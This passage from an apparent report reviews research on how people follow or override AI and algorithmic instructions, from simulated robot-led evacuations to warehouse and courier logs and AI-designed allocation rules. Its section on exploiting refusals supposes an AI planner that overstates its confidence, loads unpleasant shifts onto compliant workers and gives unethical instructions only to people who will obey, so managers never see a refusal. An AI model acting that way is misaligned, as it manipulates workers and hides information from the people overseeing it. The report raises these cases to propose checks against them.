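People did use some judgement. Those who stuck to their answers had been more confident in them initially, at about 66 out of 100. People were also less willing to switch from ally to enemy than the other way round, which suggests that they took the simulated killing seriously. A rough estimate from the first experiment's averages is that, when the AI disagreed, people gave up about 53% of their right answers and about 72% of their wrong ones. This assumes that their first answers were right as often before a disagreement as they were overall. Switching still made people less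 accurate, because most of their first answers were right.

The same calculation for the second experiment gives 70% for right answers and 62% for wrong ones, which would suggest that people kept wrong answers more often than right ones. In the paper's statistical model, however, people in both experiments kept right answers more often. Because these results conflict, the second experiment is poor evidence of how well people can tell when to switch.

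Holbrook and colleagues think participants might reasonably have concluded from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty, but few people would have noticed that it disagreed too often. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical participant in the first experiment about four times in 12, and this one disagreed about six times. In the second experiment, participants also rated the robot as better at the task than they were, and someone who believes that should usually switch when it disagrees. The experiments therefore show how much people trust an unfamiliar machine they cannot check, but they provide little evidence about whether people stop following it once they have evidence that it is wrong.

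### Whether a humanlike AI gets more compliance

The UC Merced evacuation study found that students were more likely to follow a robot that looked more humanlike. 홍 reports that 69% followed the humanlike robot and 49% the less humanlike one, while Подмосковье сегодня gives 46–49% for the second. If the team split students evenly among these two robots and the one that switched itself off, each robot led about 100 students. A gap of 20 percentage points would then be too large to attribute to chance, though the true gap could be between 7 and 33 points.

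Sidney Scott-Sharoni ran four experiments for her doctorate in psychology at Georgia Tech. According to Rambler's *Неожиданный эффект*, a Russian report on the work, people rated humanlike agents more highly but followed the advice of robotic ones more often. In the first experiment, people answered questions, saw an AI's answers and could then change their own. The more humanlike the agent seemed to them, the less often they changed their answers. In the second, a voice gave moral advice, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you, and a robotic voice influenced people more than a humanlike one.

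In the third, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated less and less over time with a humanlike agent but steadily with a robotic one. In the fourth, a simulated ride in a self-driving car, people didn't always comply with either kind of agent, but the humanlike one again had less effect. Scott-Sharoni's explanation is that people consider machines more objective than humans, so an agent that sounds human loses some of that advantage.

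How much people liked the robot or agent can't explain both sets of results. In the evacuation study, students who liked the robot were more likely to follow it, and liking it mattered more than how intelligent they thought it was. In Scott-Sharoni's study, participants liked the humanlike agents more but followed them less.

The drone experiments count against the idea that the two researchers mean different things by "humanlike", and that a robot with a face and arms might attract followers even if a human-sounding voice doesn't. In the second experiment, people switched in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot, 68.9% with a camera-equipped box that talked in the same way, and 65.1% with a box that mostly showed its advice as text. Conversation therefore seems to have mattered more than looks, and it slightly *increased* compliance. In the first experiment, it made no difference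 whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

Danger is a more promising explanation. The UC Merced team argues that severe stress narrows people's attention and strengthens their urge to lean on others, which would lead them to favour whatever most resembles a companion. A quiz or a restaurant bill produces no such urge, so people can consider which source is more objective. The drone task fits reasonably well between these cases and severe danger, since it was tense but not frightening, and humanlike design had only a small effect.

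The difference may also depend on when the AI makes mistakes. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) had 50 people hold conversations and make joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. For some, Pepper made eye contact, nodded and gestured, while for the others it spoke the same words but hardly moved. According to the Israeli news site סרוגים (*הבעות פנים ברובוטים*), Pepper made no mistakes in the first two meetings, then began to interrupt, reason badly and give irrelevant answers. The expressive Pepper's influence on people's decisions fell by more than half. Brain scans suggested that people treated the expressive version's errors as a breach of manners, and the scans showed no similar response to the still version.

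A humanlike AI might therefore have more influence until people see it make a mistake, and then lose more of it. The evacuation study doesn't quite fit this, since the humanlike robot had already got lost twice. But the robot got lost on a tour, when nothing was at stake, and students may not have connected this with its advice in a fire.

One experiment could test these explanations together. Researchers would give the same advice in a humanlike voice and a robotic one, in a calm task and a frightening one, and make some of the advice wrong. If danger explains the difference, people should follow the humanlike voice more than the robotic one only in the frightening task. If people simply think robotic voices are more objective, they should follow the robotic voice more in both tasks.

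The test must include wrong advice, because designers who choose a voice that gets more compliance may just be turning Ben into Ana. In *How I AI*, a UC Merced interview, Holbrook recommends that designers avoid making robots too humanlike in some contexts, because people already trust them too much. That follows from his own results, but if Scott-Sharoni's results apply in those contexts, more people would follow a robot's mistakes if it were less humanlike.

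### What helps people notice errors

People seem most likely to stop following an AI when they see it fail at the current task. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes Robinette's team as saying that the only method they found to stop people following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency. Earlier errors had no visible effect in their study, and didn't stop most of the UC Merced students.

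It would be rash to depend on people to stop following an AI after they see it make a mistake, because the first visible error in a fire may be the one that kills people. People may also reject good advice after one mistake. Halving a robot's influence is an improvement only if most of the advice people then ignore is bad.

An AI can instead warn people where it is likely to be wrong. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Predictions* with 272 people in the United States. Participants used details such as age, job and education to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. After 10 practice rounds, they made 40 judgements for a bonus of up to $4, and learned after each one whether they were right. One group worked alone. The others had help from an AI that was right 32 times out of 40, about as often as the one in the sorting office.

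| What people saw | Average share right |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Anyone who copied the AI every time would have scored 80%. People who saw only its answers scored slightly lower, even with feedback after every judgement. Telling them the AI's overall accuracy didn't significantly improve their scores. They became more likely to follow correct suggestions, but no better at rejecting wrong ones. This makes sense, because knowing that the AI is right 80% of the time doesn't help people identify which suggestions are wrong.

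Information about the particular case worked better. People who saw a confidence figure had about twice the odds of following a correct suggestion as people who saw only the answer. The accuracy figure for similar people had about the same effect. Behzad and colleagues produced that figure by training a second, simpler model to predict where the first would go wrong. They see signs that it calibrates trust slightly better than a confidence figure, but the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

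The researchers chose the eight wrong suggestions so that the AI stated low confidence in four and misleadingly high confidence in the other four. The most important result is that the odds of people following a wrong suggestion fell by 39% when the stated confidence was low and nearly tripled when it was high, compared with when no confidence figure was shown. If 70% of people would follow a wrong suggestion with no figure beside it, a low figure would cut this to about 59% and a high one would raise it to about 87%.

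People follow the AI more when its stated confidence is high and less when it is low, whether or not the AI is right. How much this helps them depends on how often the confidence figure is accurate. In this experiment, the figure was misleading for half of the errors, and people still did better with it than without it. A company that wants to use such figures should first check them against past cases, especially errors the AI made with high confidence. A planning AI with a reason to seek compliance could also get more of it just by overstating its confidence.

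Explanations carry a similar risk. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated evacuation in which a robot pointed one way while the crowd went another. People followed the robot more often when it explained itself. That would save lives if the robot were right, but lead to deaths if it were wrong. To show that an explanation improves people's judgement, researchers would have to find that people follow good directions more and bad ones less when they are given it.

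### Whether people would behave differently in real danger

Nobody in these experiments was in danger from a real fire, and the participants may have known it. According to the Christian Science Monitor, Robinette's team considered several explanations, including this one, politeness, young people's trust in technology, and the belief that they had to follow the robot to finish the study. If people would refuse to follow the robot when their lives were at risk, 59% is far too high an estimate.

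The UC Merced team tried to make its scenes convincing with the smell of smoke, heat from a fan heater, and recordings of screams and breaking glass. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), an early account of such scenes, describes virtual people collapsing in the smoke as the robot leads the way. The students whose robot switched itself off all went to safety, so people weren't treating the fire as a joke. But this only partly answers the objection. Neither running from a pretend fire nor following a pretend robot into one is dangerous, and students who play along with whatever the scene offers would do both.

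*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* provides a better check by running the same emergency in a headset and in a building. In both versions, people were reading an article when a fire alarm went off, and a robot tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of the familiar ones nearby. People's exit choices were very similar in the two versions. The headset therefore doesn't seem to distort what people do, but the fire in the building was staged too, so behavior in both versions could differ from behavior in a real fire in the same way.

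Some evidence also suggests that realism makes people follow more. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did *not* trust a robot that had made mistakes before, but they began to forgive it when the researchers added smoke and an alarm. The pilots of the crashed Airbus and the crew of the *Royal Majesty* showed that real danger doesn't reliably stop people from following a faulty machine. We can't use those accidents to estimate how often this happens, because crews who overrule a faulty machine in time rarely make the news.

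The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how people would behave in a real fire. The differences between groups in the same experiment are more reliable, since no group was in danger, but even these could shrink or grow when people are afraid.

An organisation can test this in conditions closer to its own by planting an error in a drill. The company with two stairwells could have its evacuation system send half of the staff to clear stairs and the other half to stairs with a large sign reading "Smoke: do not enter", with a warden behind the door to stop anyone who goes in. If 95% of the first group take the clear stairs and 90% of the second group walk past the sign, the staff are barely checking the system. If only 30% of the second group walk past the sign, most of the staff are checking. The company should do this rarely and tell staff afterwards that it planted the error, or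 they will learn to ignore the system when it is right.

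## Measuring compliance at work and planning for refusals

A planted error shows how staff behave in one drill. Many people now work under algorithmic management, the use of software, with or without AI, to assign, monitor or evaluate work. They get instructions from the software all day, and their employers usually log the instructions and what the workers did. These logs cover far more decisions than any experiment, but firms keep them to run the business, and they rarely show why workers acted as they did.

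### What the logs count

An override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that people replace with their own choices. Firms count deviations when the system sets a route or a sequence of steps, and refusals when it offers jobs one at a time.

How often workers depart from software's instructions varies widely between workplaces. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers in the Alibaba Group's warehouses did so for 5.8% of packages. Supply Chain Management Review's *Learning from route plan deviations in last mile delivery* describes a large soft drinks company where three out of four deliveries in a year did not follow the planned sequence. This difference doesn't mean that drivers are less willing than packers to follow instructions, because a driver who skips one stop can put all the later ones out of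 order, while a packer who picks a different box changes only that box.

Suppose software tells a driver to visit shops A, B, C, D and E in that order, but shop B is still closed, so she visits it last. Her rate of departure from the plan is 100% if her firm counts whole routes, 80% if it counts stops reached out of turn, and 40% if it counts skipped legs, since she left out two of the five planned (A to B and B to C). If the software replans the rest of the route after each stop and its new plans match all her later choices, she departed from it once in five moves, or 20%. A firm can compare depots or years only if it uses the same count for all of them.

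A compliance rate also needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, examined 54,390 routes that couriers in Shanghai took over six months. For each move, they computed the next stop on the fastest route through all the remaining ones. Couriers went to that stop 47% of the time. The share fell from 65% when they had two packages left to under 30% when they had 14 or more. But someone choosing at random would match the computed route 50% of the time with two packages left and only 7% of the time with 14. The couriers therefore beat chance by more when they had many packages left, even though they matched the computed route less often.

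The 47% measures how often couriers' choices matched an algorithm's, which can happen without any instruction, so it isn't really a compliance rate. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul computed the routes themselves and don't know what navigation tools the couriers had, so perhaps nobody ever told the couriers to take those routes.

Couriers mostly disagreed with the algorithm because they preferred nearby stops, even when going further first would have saved time overall. By the estimated times, the median route took 54% longer than it needed to. This probably overstates the loss, because the algorithm chose the route with the shortest estimated time and so tended to include journeys whose times were underestimated. The estimates were also based only on location, time of day and day of the week, so they left out things a courier may know, such as that an office won't accept parcels before ten.

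### Why a low override rate is hard to read

If packers override 5% of instructions, they may agree with the other 95%. They may also be afraid to refuse, or not be paying attention.

Penalties can keep refusals low, whatever people think of their instructions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Instacart shoppers say they face unforgiving metrics* (2020) describes a Chicago man who filled orders for the grocery delivery company Instacart. He had to accept each order within four minutes, and he planned his bathroom trips around this limit. If he missed it, the company would remove him from the shift and might record an "incident" against him. Three incidents in a week put his job at risk. His acceptance rate would be evidence that he needed the job, but very weak evidence of whether the orders made sense.

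Inattentive and careful workers can have the same override rate. A picker who taps "confirm" within half a second of every instruction has a rate of zero, and so does one who checks each instruction and finds nothing wrong.

People can also refuse without the refusal appearing in the log. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* examines misconduct by delivery agents, some of whom mark a delivery as failed when they never attempted it. According to Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul's summary, agents do this more when the customer is unlikely to complain and the next day's attempt is likely to succeed. The worker's refusal is then logged as a customer being out.

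The refusal rate can also fall because the people who object have left. Suppose 20 of a firm's 100 couriers refuse 30% of their jobs and the other 80 refuse 5%, so the firm's overall rate is 10%. If the 20 quit and the firm doesn't replace them, the rate drops to 5%, although nobody who stayed has changed their mind.

A firm can separate these explanations if it runs its tests in a sensible order. It should first compare the log with evidence that workers don't enter themselves, such as door scans or the weight of a parcel, because false entries would spoil the later tests. It can then suspend penalties at depots chosen at random. If overrides rise there, fear was holding them down. Finally, it can plant a few harmless errors at those same depots, as in the fire drill, to see whether staff are checking. If the firm planted the errors while penalties were in force, it couldn't tell a packer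 who missed an error from one who saw it and kept quiet.

Even staff who pass all of these tests may not endorse the plan, since someone who checks every instruction can still think the whole system is unfair.

### Whether departing from the plan does harm

Managers often see overrides as harmful, and on average they can be right. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment at a car parts retailer, in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time and reduced profitability by 5.8%. But overriding raised profits on products whose sales were growing, where the tool had little history to learn from, and lowered them on products in decline. Banning overrides would have prevented the profitable ones too. A better rule would let merchants overrule the tool freely on new products and require a reason on old ones.

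Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deviation in the Alibaba warehouses. In an information deviation, the worker has information that the algorithm lacks. For example, the algorithm didn't account for whether items could fold or squash, so a packer might fit a coat into a smaller box than the one it selected. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or won't follow a fiddly instruction exactly, and takes a larger box because it is easier to fill. Both appear in the log as overrides, but the first kind calls for better data about the items and the second for simpler instructions.

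The people who follow an AI system most closely don't always benefit most. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 6,000 Instacart shoppers at about 160 stores. Researchers randomly chose some of them to receive AI guidance on finding products and moving around the store. Shoppers with the guidance picked items 3.3% faster and had a 3.8% lower refund rate. Less experienced shoppers relied on it more but didn't consistently do better, while experienced shoppers were better at combining it with their own judgement, especially on complicated orders.

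The comparison between shoppers with and without guidance is strong evidence because shoppers were randomly assigned to receive it. The comparison between experienced and inexperienced shoppers is weaker, since people who stay in the job for years may differ from newcomers in other ways. One of the researchers works for Maplebear, which runs Instacart. Still, the result is a reason for employers not to treat heavy reliance as a sign that training has worked.

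### When a bot can overrule people

When software only recommends a box, the packer still makes the decision. People react differently when software has the final word on their work. *The rise of the bot boss* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) describes a study of such a case by Jason Thatcher, Nadine Ostern and their colleagues, published in MIS Quarterly in January 2026. In 2010, Wikipedia introduced ClueBot, a program that removed vandalism such as spam and deliberate falsehoods without prior human approval. It caught about 70% of the edits that people identified as vandalism.

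The team analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders during the bot's approval process. Contributors objected to a machine overruling them. They couldn't change the bot themselves, but they could appeal to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee could make the developers revise it. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Its error rate fell over time.

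This is good evidence that pushing back can improve a system, but we can't use it to estimate how often people in other workplaces would refuse. Wikipedia's contributors are volunteers, who lose no wages by arguing, and the people who join a public debate are probably more critical than those who don't. The contributors also had somewhere to take their objections. A courier who sends the same complaint to an automated help page may get nowhere. After a few attempts she will probably stop complaining, and her silence would look like acceptance.

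Complaints are a rough guide to a bot's quality, because people judge a decision partly by whether it went their way. Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, had 1,157 people solve puzzles together online and told them that an AI manager would give a £0.50 bonus to the best player. In fact, the researchers chose the winner at random. People who won rated the manager as fairer, more competent and more trustworthy than people who lost. Winning or losing affected these ratings several times as much as whether the researchers had described the manager as capable, although losers were more forgiving of a manager described that way.

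An organisation that wants to know whether its bot is making mistakes has to check both the decisions people complain about and a sample of the ones they don't. If it counts only complaints, a bot that wrongly praises half the staff will look better than one that criticises people accurately.

Having some choice can also make people less inclined to object. In *The Making of the Good Bad Job*, the organisational researcher Lindsey Cameron distinguishes workers who mostly follow an app's nudges from those who manipulate what they feed into it. In a log, the first group would look compliant and the second defiant, but she finds that both approaches lead workers to consent, meaning they take part actively and enthusiastically in ways that serve the company. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling*, she calls the choices ride-hail drivers get small but very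 real, and warns that this kind of consent can hide deeper problems with the job. For example, a driver who enjoys outwitting the app over which rides to take may never question who sets the fares.

### AI agents as employers

Each of these systems does one narrow job, such as choosing boxes or removing vandalism. AI agents that hire and manage people could give much more varied instructions, but there is little evidence yet on how often people refuse those instructions. The agent Luna hired two people for Andon Labs' shop, which is far too few to estimate a compliance rate.

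The marketplace RentAHuman has announced how many workers registered but not how many tasks they completed, and even a count of completed tasks would be little help in measuring refusal. Suppose an AI agent offers $30 for someone to photograph a building, 1,000 people see the offer, and one accepts and takes the photograph. The completion rate is 100% among people who took the job, but 99.9% of those who saw the offer passed it over. Some of the 999 may have lived too far away, and others may have thought the request looked like preparation for a burglary. The marketplace would have to record declined tasks as well as completed ones, and ask people why they declined.

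### Advice for people who will follow only some of it

A planner can allow for refusals before it issues a plan. In the tunnel example, it could use travel times to work out who would gain by disobeying. In a workplace, it usually has to estimate this from the log.

Most planning software looks for the plan that would be best if everyone followed it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead look for the best advice to give someone who follows only part of it. They describe what that person does with a simple formula:

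**π_eff = θ × π_alg + (1 − θ) × π_base**

Here π_alg is what the algorithm advises, π_base is what the person would do out of habit, and θ is the adherence level, the probability that she follows the advice at each step. π_eff is how she actually behaves. The aim is to choose the advice that leads to the best π_eff, which may differ from the plan that would be best if she always followed it.

Suppose a courier's usual road to a depot takes 60 minutes, and a planning AI finds a shortcut through an industrial estate that takes 54. To take it, she has to follow two instructions: turn into the estate, then leave by an unmarked service road. If she turns in but then, out of habit, follows the signs, she ends up in the queue at the main gate and the trip takes 120 minutes.

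If she follows each instruction 80% of the time, she stays on the usual road on 20% of trips. On the other 80% she enters the estate, where she finds the service road 80% of the time and joins the queue 20% of the time. Those trips average 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 120 = 67.2 minutes. Her overall average is 0.8 × 67.2 + 0.2 × 60, or about 65.8 minutes, nearly six minutes longer than if the AI had said nothing.

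| Share of instructions she follows | Average trip when the AI advises the shortcut |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0 minutes |
| 50% | 73.5 minutes |
| 80% | 65.8 minutes |
| 95% | 57.4 minutes |
| All | 54.0 minutes |

Taking the shortcut is the best decision, but the AI should recommend it only to a courier who follows more than about 91% of instructions. It should recommend the usual road to anyone else. Recommending the shortcut does the most harm when the courier follows slightly less than half of the instructions, so a campaign that raised her adherence from 20% to 50% would make her trips longer.

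Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example has the same structure. An algorithm persuades someone, perhaps a doctor, to begin something unfamiliar, who then falls back on old habits and takes the wrong next step. With one choice of numbers, the usual practice is worth 0.5, while the new plan is worth 0.55 if the person always follows it but only 0.275 if they follow it half the time. They prove that for any level of adherence short of perfect, there are cases where ignoring partial adherence does arbitrarily large damage. Advice that allows for partial adherence never does worse than existing practice, because the algorithm can always recommend what people already do.

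They also give a case where partial adherence helps. If the algorithm's plan and the person's habits are wrong in different places, a mixture of the two can beat both. A firm should check whether this is happening before it tries to get rid of overrides.

The average adherence rate may not be enough to choose the right advice. The calculation for the courier assumes that she decides afresh at each instruction. Suppose instead that 80% of a firm's couriers follow every instruction and 20% follow none. Again, 80% of trips go into the estate, but now everyone who enters also finds the service road, so the average trip takes 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 60 = 55.2 minutes. The AI should recommend the shortcut to these couriers, but not to couriers who decide afresh each time. A log of turns into the estate would look the same for both groups, so the firm also has to record whether the same people follow successive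 instructions.

### Changing the instruction, or letting people change it

In working warehouses, Sun and colleagues tested a plan that allows for refusals. They used past data to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the algorithm's instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. For the targeted packages, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing took 4.5% less time on average.

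The workers in this experiment overrode instructions less often because the instructions moved closer to what they would have done anyway. This presumably also saved time, since fewer workers tried a tight box first and then gave up on it. A manager who saw only the lower override rate might wrongly conclude that the workers had become more obedient.

The forecasts weren't perfect, either. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet say that the team targeted packages with a predicted chance of more than 50% that workers would overrule the instruction. But under the old algorithm, workers took a larger box for only 29.5% of those packages. If the prediction was meant as a probability, it was much too high, and some of the instructions the team adjusted probably didn't need changing.

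A planner can learn more from departures from its plans if it also has data on how well they turned out. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) describes a contest that Amazon ran with MIT because drivers often left the routes its software had planned. Contestants received 3,052 past routes, each with the driver's actual order of stops and a quality grade of high, medium or low. They had to predict the order that drivers would choose on new routes. The grades matter because an algorithm that copied every driver would learn their bad habits along with their knowledge of the streets.

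Letting people adjust the advice themselves may be simpler. In experiments published in 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. A warehouse could similarly let packers move up or down one box size without giving a reason. The boxes will fit better when packers have information the algorithm lacks, and a mistake of one size can't do much damage.

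But in the same experiments, people cared about having some control and were fairly insensitive to how much they had. An employer could exploit this by offering a choice that changes nothing important, such as letting couriers swap the third and fourth stops on a route that is too long for the day. More couriers might then accept the route even though it would still be too long.

### How a planner can exploit refusals

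An AI planner that can predict refusals can avoid them without improving the plan. Suppose a warehouse has 20 late shifts to fill in a month and two people who can work them. Carla refuses 30% of the shifts she is offered, and Dev refuses 5%. If the AI offers each of them ten, they will fill 16.5 on average. If it offers all 20 to Dev, he will fill 19 on average.

An AI whose only goal is to fill shifts will therefore give Dev all of them, much as the rationing AI put the whole burden on the hill. This lowers the refusal rate from 17.5% to 5%. The AI's forecast is equally accurate whether Dev rarely refuses because he likes working at night or because he has a sick child and can't risk losing the job.

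The AI can also ask for more than it needs. If couriers usually deliver 80% of their list, an AI that needs 40 deliveries will assign 50. Couriers who skip part of the list have a reasonable day, while the most conscientious ones deliver all 50.

Both tricks depend on people not noticing. Once Dev realises that Carla gets fewer late shifts because she says no, he has a good reason to say no too, and the AI's estimate of his adherence will be out of date. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's basic model leaves this out because it assumes that the advice doesn't affect the adherence level.

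One sensible limit is to let an AI use predicted refusals to change what a task involves, but not to decide who has to do an unpleasant one. Alibaba's new algorithm changed the box, whereas sending all the awkward parcels to the packers who complained least would have been much worse. An employer can check for this by comparing how many late shifts, long routes or heavy loads each person gets with how often they have refused work. If the people who never refuse get the worst work, the AI's assignments are exploiting their compliance, whether or not anyone designed it that way.

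Refusals are also useful information, but an AI that plans around them can prevent managers from seeing them. This would be especially harmful for unethical instructions, which employees seem more willing to resist when they come from an AI. If the AI learns to give such instructions only to people who will carry them out, no refusal will reach anyone who could stop the AI. Employers should therefore record the refusals that the AI predicted and avoided, and have a person review them.

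The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, will soon require companies that organise work through apps and websites to explain decisions like these. They must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. They must also have enough trained staff with the authority to overrule those systems, and protect those staff from punishment for using it. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker is entitled to written reasons and can ask for a review, which the company must answer within two weeks. The directive also forbids companies from using automated systems to put undue pressure on workers.

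These rules would help the courier whose complaint leads only to a help page, because a named company would have to answer her. They would help Dev less, because a two-week review of one shift wouldn't show that the AI gives him every such shift. He would need figures for the whole warehouse, and if he works directly for an ordinary retailer, the directive doesn't cover him. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so in October 2026 even a platform courier can't assume that her country's courts will enforce these rights.

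## Measuring endorsement separately from compliance

Suppose 20 packers work at the warehouse where the AI gives Dev all 20 late shifts a month, and each of them used to work one late shift a month. The log shows nearly full compliance, but Dev is the only packer who has to do anything hard under the new rota. To find out whether the packers agree with the rota, their manager has to ask them or give them a choice.

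### Five measures and what they miss

The manager could try each rota for a month, then hold a secret ballot and use the winner. If everyone votes for the rota that suits them, the AI's rota wins by 19 to 1. This shows that most packers prefer it to the old one, but not how strongly, and any rota would look popular beside a bad enough alternative. The vote also doesn't show what they think people ought to do, since some who voted for the AI's rota may think it unfair to Dev.

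Willingness to pay to leave a plan does measure strength of feeling. The manager asks each packer how much monthly pay they would give up to go back to one late shift, then draws a price at random. Anyone whose figure is at least that high pays the price and goes back. A packer has no reason to lie, because her figure affects whether she leaves but not what she pays. If Dev would give up $150 to leave, and the others would each give up $5 to keep the new rota, his loss outweighs their total gain of $95. But if Dev has a sick child and can spare only $40, the AI's rota comes out ahead, though he dislikes it just as much. The measure also misses concern for others, because a colleague who thinks Dev is being treated unfairly may pay nothing to leave a rota that suits her.

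Stated approval is the easiest measure to collect, and the manager can ask directly whether people ought to follow the plan. The same person may give opposite answers to "Are you happy with your shifts?" and "Is this a fair way to share late shifts?", so the wording matters. People also give up nothing by answering, so they may say whatever seems polite or safe. They should answer anonymously, because many people in the moral dilemma experiment agreed with a human majority aloud but disagreed on paper.

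Asking again after six months gives any novelty or pressure time to wear off, and people know more by then. Dev may have quit, and the AI may have given his shifts to the next most obliging packer. But people can also get used to a bad plan, as the households on the hill got used to weak taps, so a rise in approval doesn't prove the plan has improved. The manager should also ask the people who left.

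Finally, the manager could stop monitoring individuals and suspend penalties. This would rule out fear as a reason to comply, but not habit or self-interest. Nineteen of the packers would go on complying just by going home on time. People can also stop following a plan they endorse, like the man who supported saving water but filled his swimming pool. The manager would still need a measure of the result that doesn't track individuals, such as how many parcels the whole warehouse sends out late.

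### Voting on an AI's rule for sharing money

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used votes both to train an AI and to test it. In the study's investment game, four players received coins in each of 10 rounds and chose how many to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60%. A referee then divided the fund among the players. One player always received 10 coins a round, and the other three all received the same amount, between 2 and 10.

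The team compared the AI's way of dividing the fund with three simpler rules. Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and the other three each put in all 4 of theirs, so the fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. A "strict egalitarian" rule gives everyone 6.8. A "libertarian" rule pays people in proportion to what they put in, so the richer player gets 8 and the others get 6.4 each. A "liberal egalitarian" rule pays them in proportion to the *share* of their coins that they put in, so she gets 3.9, which is less than she put in, and the others get 7.8 each. If she then stops contributing, there is much less to divide.

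To train the AI, the researchers recorded thousands of people playing the game and built neural networks that imitated them. These simulated players voted for whichever rule paid them more relative to the coins they had started with. The AI then played the game with them repeatedly, adjusting its rule to win more of their votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. The team tested the resulting rule on new people, used the data to improve the simulated players, and repeated the process.

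The resulting rule was close to liberal egalitarian, but it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. The researchers had given the AI no memory of earlier rounds so that they could describe its rule simply.

People played 10 rounds under the AI's rule and 10 under a rival rule, then voted on which rule to use in a final paid game. The chance of getting each rule equalled its share of the four votes, so every vote counted and nobody could gain by voting against their own preference. The table shows the share of votes for the AI's rule.

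| Coins per round | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player 10, the others 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% |
| One player 10, the others 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% |
| One player 10, the others 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% |
| One player 10, the others 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% |
| Everyone 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% |
| All groups | 66% | 61% | 55% |

The AI's rule won more votes than each rival overall, but its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small, and it lost to that rule where inequality was greatest. It received 47% of the votes in the two most unequal conditions combined, and Koster and colleagues conclude that neither rule was reliably more popular there.

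In the most unequal condition, simulated players gave the AI's rule 51% of their votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, while real people gave it 44%. When everyone had 10 coins, simulated players gave it 52% and real people gave it 65%. A developer who relied on the simulated votes would have expected a near tie in both cases.

The team also trained 61 former players as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Players preferred the AI's rule to the referees' decisions 63% of the time, partly because the referees rewarded poorer players too little for contributing generously.

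These votes are good evidence of what players preferred, because the players had tried both rules and had money at stake, but they are weaker evidence of endorsement. The best predictor of a player's vote was which referee they thought would be better for *them*. Their answers about fairness predicted it less well. Asking players which rule four strangers ought to use would have come closer to measuring endorsement. Players also had to work out the rules from the payouts and knew the referees only as A and B, so their votes don't show whether they would accept an AI's right to divide their money.

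*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor AI called HCMD-zero, which learns without researchers having to think of rival rules. People try two versions of a random rule and vote, the AI learns from simulated copies of those people, and a new group votes on two versions of the improved rule. After about seven cycles, the AI's rule was more popular than strong rules that people had devised. But Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues warn that people who know the AI is learning from them may change their behaviour to influence the rule, much as Dev might start refusing shifts after seeing it work for Carla.

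Other planners in this line of research are designed to improve results rather than win votes. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), the AI learned to maximise players' total earnings from a shared resource. It temporarily gave less to people who kept everything for themselves, and players ended up with roughly equal gains. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) aims for more cooperation and a resource that lasts, in a model where individuals change their strategies according to local payoffs. These are reasonable goals, but reaching them doesn't show that people would choose the plan.

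### Accepting an AI's advice about whom to deal with

A planner can also leave each decision to the people it advises and record what they do. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) studied groups of 16 people, each linked to some of the others as neighbours. In each of 15 rounds, players could either keep their money or cooperate, which cost them 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. An AI planner then recommended links to make or break, and players could accept or reject its advice.

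Cooperation began at about 70% on average. By the last round it had risen to 77.7% with the AI planner. It had fallen to 42.8% in groups whose links never changed, to 57.0% with random recommendations, and to 61.2% with a simpler program that separated cooperators from everyone else. The AI planner instead moved uncooperative players into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators.

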